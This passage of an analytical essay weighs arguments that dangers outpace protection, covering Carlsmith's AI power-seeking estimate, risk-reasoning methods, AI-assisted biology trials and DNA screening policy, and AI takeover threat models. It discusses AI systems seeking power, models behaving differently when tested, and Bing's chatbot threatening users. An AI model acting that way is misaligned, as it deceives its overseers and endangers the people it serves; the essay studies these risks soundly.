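| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

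Multiplying the six gives about 5 per cent. By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his central estimate was unstable, moving between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. His lowest and highest figures for the premises gave results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. He also called the product a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for this.

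Carlsmith also discussed an objection called the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final probability. Twelve steps at 90 per cent each give 28 per cent, even if most of those steps deserved 99. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He acknowledged that this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

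Other researchers who reviewed the argument put in their own numbers, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave figures that multiply to about 44 per cent but put the overall risk at 65 per cent. The method doesn't produce agreement, but it does show where people disagree. For example, Thorstad, whose overall estimate was the lowest, gave the third premise 0.1 per cent, while Carlsmith had given it 40 per cent.

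Thorstad has since explained his doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Carlsmith's third and fourth premises rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporters of the argument have to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad thinks none of the leading arguments shows this.

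By contrast, the 65 per cent given to the first premise now looks too low, because AI has advanced so far since 2021. Raising it to 95 per cent and leaving the other five premises unchanged gives an overall probability of about 7.5 per cent, so most of the disagreement must be about the later premises.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Multiplying premises gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

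P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The reader's overall estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all the risk coming from the possibility that the report is wrong.

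For most reports, the chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was at most 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. It can be in the model, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo test overlooked how much energy one form of lithium would add. It can also be in the arithmetic, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

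Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the earth. A safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, put one such risk below two in a billion per year. The study needed about 30 steps to reach that figure. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk it reported. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on the earth's survival so far without allowing for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

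*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an even smaller figure. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so we learn almost nothing about the real risk from this number, except that a well-informed physicist thought it negligible.

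The remedy is to find more arguments that don't share the same weak points. Mangano's published analysis of black holes, for instance, gives one reason they would evaporate, another reason stable ones would be harmless, and a third argument based on the survival of very dense stars. The collider would be dangerous only if all three failed.

The formula also lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose an outpacing argument implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and who would put the risk at 2 per cent without it, should arrive at 46 per cent. If the argument implies a 10 per cent chance, the result is 6 per cent. An informal argument with six premises about the future is much more likely to be flawed than a physics paper, so nobody should be nearly certain of catastrophe, or of safety, because of one such argument.

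### Who has to prove what

The 2 per cent in that example is a prior, which is what somebody believes before considering the argument. When there is little evidence, the conclusion depends largely on the prior, and people who disagree about the burden of proof often have different priors.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad discusses the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He holds that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. That evidence would raise the claim's probability from 0.1 per cent to only 2 per cent, but from 20 per cent to 83 per cent.

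Thorstad's principle is sound, but an outpacing argument contains both ordinary and extraordinary claims. Protection has been late so often that premise 2 needs only ordinary evidence. Premises 1 and 5 need much more, because there is no precedent for a technology doing existential harm. A speaker who gives many examples of late protection is supporting the premise that needs the least evidence.

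In the 2026 paper, Thorstad also says that the concern governments and donors now show about AI should rest on an equally strong argument. He mentions an international summit in 2023, over 600 million dollars for one non-profit organisation and a Californian bill. This seems to confuse the evidence needed to believe a claim with the evidence needed to act on it. A summit costs little and commits nobody to much, so a modest chance of catastrophe could justify one. Legislation that restricts what companies can build would need a stronger case.

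Ben Garfinkel observes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risk worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. To explain this, he suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat, they might reasonably give it something like a 10 per cent chance of leading to existential disaster by default. In about nine cases out of ten, a clearer understanding would make them less worried. Researchers can get that understanding for climate change, because they have tested models and records of past temperature changes. For misaligned AI, they have had to rely on loose analogies and on systems that may be very unlike future ones, so they remain about as worried as they were at first.

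This could mean that AI ranks so high among existential risks mostly because it is hard to study. But Garfinkel points out that the worry can still be rational. Suppose a clear analysis would have a 90 per cent chance of showing that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of showing that it is 99 per cent. Until somebody does the analysis, the right estimate is about 10 per cent, even though the danger will probably turn out to be small. It also follows that funding the analysis is one of the most useful things anyone can do.

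Others think such estimates should not influence governments at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The estimates of forecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

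A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is otherwise just as good but never goes below 1 per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart confidently. The second forecaster might put a one in a million risk at 1 per cent, and nobody could realistically detect the error from their scores.

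Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes its citizens reasons they could accept. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A reader commenting under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI would make it worse. The reader adds that a good policy should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several, partly because they make it possible to hold forecasters to account.

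Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published numbers are weak evidence, but a government that ignores them is still relying on an estimate. If it turns down the billion-dollar programme described above, it is acting as though the chance of the pandemic were below 0.0025 per cent, and it needs to justify that figure too.

### When waiting is dangerous

People who favour acting early often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its most common form holds that when the possible harm is serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures to prevent it. Stronger forms would forbid any activity until somebody proves it safe. These are hard to defend because precautions also carry risks. A ban on research with dangerous viruses might prevent an accident but delay a vaccine.

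*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the moderate version, arguing that people should take a warning seriously even at a low probability when the stakes are high. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA managers dismissed a warning from engineers. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate a precise risk. Risk managers seldom have them, and must use rough estimates whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

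The shuttle's earlier successes were weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the decades without nuclear war are. Even if the risk had been 10 per cent on every flight, *Challenger* would have had a 39 per cent chance of completing its first nine flights.

In a familiar objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", a stranger says that the world will end unless you hand over your wallet. If a big enough disaster justifies action at any probability, however small, it seems that you should pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept those probabilities, but even someone who gives a 5 per cent estimate only a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at zero, ends up with a risk of 0.5 per cent. For dangers with no plausible mechanism, Ord and colleagues answer differently.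 Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which by design recommends no particular policy.

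Estimating dates can make this dilemma easier to manage, because whether it is reasonable to wait for evidence depends on how long a response takes. Suppose a danger will probably arrive in 12 years, conclusive evidence will take five years to gather, and protection will take ten years to put in place. A government that waits for the evidence will be three years late. If protection takes only four years, the government can wait and still have three years to spare.

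The same disagreement came up over "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence.

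Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have received money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues compare this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent years calling for more research in order to delay regulation. They add that five of the article's 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose.

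The comparison with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that the demand is unreasonable. By the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking killed people, and nobody has evidence of that kind for an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 aims for such rules. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though they didn't say what regulators should do about it. So the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A rule that makes companies report accidents isn't highly committal, and it would supply some of the evidence needed to justify a stricter rule.

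### A standard to use

An outpacing argument deserves serious attention if the person making it can do the following:

1. Give each claim a date and state it in terms that somebody could measure.
2. Measure how fast both the danger and the protection are moving, in the same unit and at the same stage of use.
3. Estimate how much protection will speed up in response, what will trigger the response and how long it will take.
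4. Give each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, and say how likely the whole argument is to be wrong.
5. Name in advance some findings that would lower their confidence.

"Biotechnology is outrunning regulation" fails the first test because no event could prove it false. A claim that passes is "By the end of 2032, five people with ordinary laboratory training will be able to make a virus as contagious as measles within a year", since everyone will be able to find out whether it was wrong.

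The last test, and the one people most often skip, is whether someone can name a finding that would lower their confidence in the argument. Suppose someone thinks an argument has an even chance of being right. They put the chance that most laboratories will adopt a certain safeguard within two years at 10 per cent if the argument is right and 60 per cent if it is wrong. If the laboratories do adopt it, confidence in the argument should fall from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent. If they don't, it should rise to about 69 per cent. Anyone who would count the absence of the safeguard as support for the argument has to count its adoption as evidence against it. Someone who can't name such a finding is probably not basing their confidence on evidence, and this applies equally to a person who is confident that all will be well.

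An argument should have to meet a higher standard on these tests when the action its supporters propose would be more burdensome or harder to undo.

| Proposed action | Cost and reversibility | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for research that measures the danger | Cheap, and easy to stop | A plausible argument with no obvious false premise |
| Make companies or laboratories report accidents | Modest, and easy to repeal | Some evidence that the danger is growing and that outsiders can't see it |
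| Require costly safeguards or a temporary pause | Expensive, and mostly reversible | Both speeds measured, and reason to think that the response will otherwise come too late |
| Ban a technology for good or police it worldwide | Extremely expensive, and hard to undo | Strong support for all six premises, and evidence that the measure would work without creating a worse danger |

Doing nothing can have irreversible effects too. Once the design of a weapon is public, no government can make it secret again, so a year's delay may permanently remove the option of keeping it secret. But temporary measures tend to become permanent, because officials and companies adapt to them. A legislature can reduce this problem by writing an end date into the law, together with the findings that would justify renewing it.

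## Applying the steps to engineered pathogens

A common outpacing argument about biotechnology is that the ability to make dangerous pathogens will spread faster than the ability to detect and stop them. This claim is too vague to check without a date, a group of people and a size of disaster. A more precise version would be that by a certain year, people with a certain amount of training will be able to make a virus that could kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, and that screening, detection and vaccines will not be able to keep deaths below that level.

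Governments have had biological weapons programmes for generations. The claim is about how far the ability spreads, so it should be judged by what people with much less skill and money can do, not by the skills of the best laboratories.

### What has become easier

Reading, editing and making DNA have all become cheaper. Basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars online, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that companies now make longer stretches of DNA to order, and that laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make it on site.

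Cheap equipment doesn't much help someone who doesn't know how to use it. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argued that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, whereas for nuclear terrorism it was access to materials. Biologists learn much of what they know in the lab, especially how to tell why an experiment has failed. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether AI can supply that skill.

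Written tests suggest that it can. The non-profit SecureBio helped to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Virologists with doctorates scored 22.1 per cent in their own areas of expertise, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (April 2025). By 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, as Hindustan Times reports. Novices who took the test with the help of AI scored 28 per cent, which is better than the experts but only about half the models' own score, so the novices failed to get much of what the models could have told them.

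The 28 per cent comes from a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that accuracy rose only from about 5 per cent to 17. The multiple is large because the starting accuracy was so low, and people who are wrong five times out of six would struggle to finish any process in which every step has to work.

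### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on tasks that represented the skills needed to make a virus, though none involved a dangerous virus. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

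Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI had an effect. On the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55 per cent of the other group did, which is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing.

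Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a tenfold improvement, but AI may have helped a fair amount or not at all.

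The result surprised experts and superforecasters, who had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. One of the models in the trial, o3, had beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's authors. High test scores evidently didn't carry over to laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

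A likely explanation is that nobody can learn to handle cells from text. Another possible explanation is bad advice. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire. Better chatbots may not help novices much if they fail because they lack practice, but the next model could help them a good deal more if they fail because the chatbot is wrong.

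The trial's other limits could bias its result in either direction. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

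Newer evidence is more limited. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But Reflection also says the small sample and one extreme result limit what the trial can establish. Those limits are reasons to draw no conclusion about whether the models help. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

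Other developers have reversed the burden of proof. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. A company can describe the same data as "we could not rule it out" or "we found no sign of it", so a reader should check which claim it is making.

Trained biologists may also be more important to watch than novices. They can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might make them dangerous sooner, and the big laboratory trial did not include them. The biologist Drew Endy considers the effect of today's chatbots on the risk relatively limited and is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford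 University and the Arc Institute have already used such models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

### How far protection has come

Screening of DNA orders, in which a supplier checks who the customer is and what they want to buy, is the protection with the clearest dates. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins the history of screening in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that the technology could be misused. In the mid-2000s, companies developed screening software for voluntary use. In April 2024, the US government published a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025, the president ordered officials to revise or replace the framework (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

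The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes several improvements:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The 2024 framework began with stretches of 200, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.
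- A federal institute will test the screening systems, where the government used to take suppliers' word for it.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not cleared.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years.

The policy applies only to people who take federal research money, so suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The institute's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, calls the existing arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants a law that covers every supplier. Bills to do this are before both houses of Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic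 acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt the American standard to keep selling to American laboratories.

Counting from 2002, this protection will be 25 years late in October 2027, and it will still cover only part of one country. But in 2002 only expert scientists could do what the poliovirus team had done. If the danger begins when novices can do it, the trial suggests that it had not begun by the summer of 2025, and screening could still arrive first. Counting from when novices can do it seems fairer, because the claim is about the spread of the ability. That is still no reason to relax, because nobody knows when novices, or people with a little training, will be able to do it.

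Screening is meant to prevent an outbreak. Once one has begun, protection depends on how quickly people notice it and how quickly they can make and distribute a vaccine. Covid is still the most complete test of both. Chinese officials reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, and scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna designed a vaccine within days. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. A year later, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than a tenth of people in the poorest countries had.

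In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of the world recognising a new threat. Suppose officials notice a virus when 100 people have it, and infections double every five days. If nothing slowed it, the virus would reach eight billion people in about 130 days. A vaccine that took 326 days would come too late. One that took 100 days would come just in time to be of some use, though factories and clinics would still need months to deliver it. Noticing the virus at 100 infections instead of 10,000 would gain 33 days. Real epidemics slow down before they reach everyone, partly because people stay at home, and this gives vaccines more time to help.

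Trials, factories and distribution, rather than vaccine design, are therefore now the main limits on speed, and better biology does little to hurry them. Anyone who says that detection or vaccines have become faster since covid should be able to point to a timed result, not just a plan to produce a vaccine in 100 days.

People have responded to the danger before any disaster from an engineered virus, which is encouraging for premise 3. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with 100 million pounds of public money and up to 200 million in commitments from companies. A new US policy creates a single board to review the most dangerous kinds of research, and some projects officials paused in 2025 remain suspended until agencies have their reviews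 in place, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. AI companies block suspicious questions and vet users who want advanced biological help (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), but these controls work only on models the companies run themselves.

The response is slow, though. The American screening policy will have taken 29 months to go from presidential order to full effect. In roughly the first year of that period, the best AI score on the virology test rose from 44 per cent to about 60. Policy delays and test scores can't be compared directly, and the laboratory trial gives reason not to read too much into the scores, but a government that needs over two years to replace one rule is poorly placed to deal with surprises.

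### Whether anyone would do it

Biological attacks are very rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives two reasons. Most people have no wish to commit terrorism, as the researcher David Manheim points out in the article, and the few who do seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will supply that expertise. He writes that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it."

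Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack shows that some groups want to commit mass murder. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it tried biological weapons before it turned to gas, but it is not known to have killed anybody with them. This failure supports the view that skill was the obstacle, which implies that such groups would be more dangerous if the skill were easier to acquire.

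State laboratories and accidents by professionals could cause a disaster, as terrorists could, even if the ability to engineer pathogens never spreads to novices. Anthropic has blocked requests about pathogens that seem to have come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr. The possibility of an accident is why the origin of covid decided the bet between Rees and Pinker.

### What forecasters expect

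The most careful attempt to quantify the danger is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups, and finally read what other groups had written. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions that would resolve soonest and, on some questions, for predicting other participants' answers.

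One question was how likely it was that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. One per cent is about 80 million people, several times as many as covid killed. The table gives the median answers at the end of the tournament.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

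Clancy converts these answers into yearly risks. The experts' answers imply a risk of 0.18 per cent a year until 2030, 0.35 per cent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 per cent after that. The superforecasters' risk changes little over the same periods, from 0.04 per cent to 0.06 and back to 0.05. Even the more worried group appears to expect protection to catch up in the second half of the century. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, because the changes are small compared with the disagreement among participants, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risks.

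The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how high people put the long-term risks. Some of the questions concerned bioweapons, but none could test a forecast for 2050. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, so a simple forecast of no change did better than the typical participant.

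The forecasters' mistakes are more informative than their scores. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups also overestimated clean technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. An outpacing argument predicts that dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner than expected and protective ones later. These results fit that pattern, but a handful of questions outside biology can't establish it.

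The participants also stopped forecasting a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People who expected slower AI progress probably gave too little weight to AI's effect on biology. AI could raise or lower the risk, since it may also speed up vaccine development, but the forecasts deserve less confidence now than in 2022.

### Whether faster science is worth the danger

Clancy uses these forecasts to ask whether speeding up science as a whole would be good if it also let small groups make terrible viruses sooner. In the simplest version of the model, a parent could delay science by one year, which would spare their child one year of extra danger. If the yearly chance of dying in a biological disaster is d, the delay saves, on average, d of the child's life and, because a child who dies has no children, d of the grandchild's life as well. Going ahead without the delay therefore loses an average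 of 2d lifetimes.

The benefit goes to the grandchild. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent, which makes a life about 0.125 per cent better, and lengthens lives enough to add another 0.261 per cent. Science is worth having if the benefit is greater than the cost:

2d < 0.125% + 0.261%

The two sides are equal when d is about 0.19 per cent a year. In Clancy's fuller model the break-even point is roughly 0.15 per cent, or about 12 million extra deaths in an average year at today's population. Clancy derives a value for d of about 0.002 per cent from the superforecasters' answers and 0.04 per cent from the experts'. Even the experts' figure is only about a quarter of the break-even point, so both groups' forecasts favour faster science, as long as humanity does not go extinct.

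Extinction changes the calculation because it also takes away every later generation. The expected loss is then the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the whole future, and the experts' estimate of that chance is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, using the experts' estimate, faster science is a bad bet for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present human welfare. If that threshold rises in proportion as the risk falls, it would be around 14,000 years using the superforecasters' estimate. Whether to speed up science depends on which group is right and how much the distant future matters. Historical data can't settle either question, though Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

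The two groups disagree more about worse disasters. The experts' estimate of the chance that a pandemic kills 1 per cent of humanity by 2050 is about five times the superforecasters'. Their estimate of average deaths is 20 times as high, and their estimate of the chance of extinction is 140 times as high. Most of the dispute is therefore about how bad an engineered pandemic could get, rather than whether one will happen.

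Clancy's question is also a narrow one, about whether faster science is worth the danger. Even if it is, the danger could still be serious, and differential technological development remains an option whichever group is right.

### The verdict, premise by premise

| Premise | How well supported | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The technology will be able to cause an existential catastrophe | Judgement. A pandemic worse than covid is plausible, but a virus that could end humanity has no precedent | Strong biological reasons why a virus cannot be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious, or why it can |
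| 2. Protection will not be in place by then | Well supported for today, less so for the date that matters | A law covering all DNA suppliers in the main producing countries, and a vaccine delivered in a timed exercise |
| 3. Protection will not speed up enough | Open. People are responding early but slowly | Whether the 2027 screening rules start on time and extend to private buyers |
| 4. Someone will use the capability or set it off | Fairly well supported if the ability spreads widely, and for accidents even if it doesn't | A larger laboratory trial with current models, including trained biologists |
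| 5. The harm will be existential in scale | Judgement, with a 140-fold disagreement | Evidence on whether isolated populations could keep such a virus out |
| 6. Humanity will not recover | Very little evidence either way | Studies of how many survivors, with what skills, could rebuild |

If "existential" is replaced by "very large", the first four premises make a good case that engineered pathogens could kill tens of millions of people this century. The experts' median estimate of the chance is about one in ten, and the superforecasters' is one in 25. Either estimate would justify paying for compulsory screening, better detection and faster vaccines, which would also help against natural pandemics.

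The existential conclusion also needs premises 5 and 6, which have the least support. Several Pacific island countries kept covid out almost entirely until 2022, which suggests that it would be hard for a virus to reach everyone, though a worse virus might be harder to keep out and the islands depend on supplies from elsewhere. Repeating the laboratory trial could change the estimate for premise 4 substantially within a year. If, say, 30 per cent of the people with AI and 6 per cent of those without it finished the core tasks, the claim that the ability is spreading would be much stronger, but the estimated chance that a pandemic would kill everybody would hardly change.

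Premise 5 is harder to test, because the most direct way to find out whether a virus could kill everyone would be to look for such a virus. Researchers can instead study how long people on islands, in remote towns and in sealed buildings could hold out, and what they would run short of first.

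## Applying the steps to advanced AI

The usual claim about AI is that systems will become able to overpower humanity before anyone can align them reliably and before governments can control how companies build them. The steps for judging this claim are the same as for pathogens, but they are harder to apply because an AI model, unlike a virus, may behave differently when it is being tested. This makes some of the most encouraging evidence about protection hard to trust.

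### Three versions of the claim

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for both the growth of AI and the research into making it safe. Investment in training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. Together, those rates imply that the effective computing power behind a leading model was growing about tenfold a year. Only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The paper calls for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities.

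One of these figures is a growth rate and the other is a share of effort, so they don't show how large the gap is. But the paper concludes only that people may irreversibly lose control of AI, and it gives no probability. It also describes how catastrophe could happen without a hostile system. Companies and governments might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and because those that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't.

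Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, and there are four main ways that could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
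- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these layers of safety is enough to prevent catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate the chance of catastrophe by asking how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is 50 per cent for every layer, humanity has about a 6 per cent chance of destruction. To put the risk below 1 per cent, someone would have to think each layer more than 68 per cent likely to hold after the earlier ones had failed. Cappelen and colleagues argue that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence.

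The argument covers a few thousand years, which makes it easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to do now. Over 3,000 years, even a 0.1 per cent risk each year leaves only a 5 per cent chance of survival. The argument would also move the burden of proof to optimists, who would have to explain how humanity will survive. That seems unfair, because nobody could have named in advance the measures that protected the ozone layer either.

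Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has given the most urgent version. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces his November 2026 lecture in Toronto, in which he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone would be as unable to stop them as one person would be to stop the US military. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hoped the actual chance was much lower because they won't. He added that no model or set of past cases supports a particular number.

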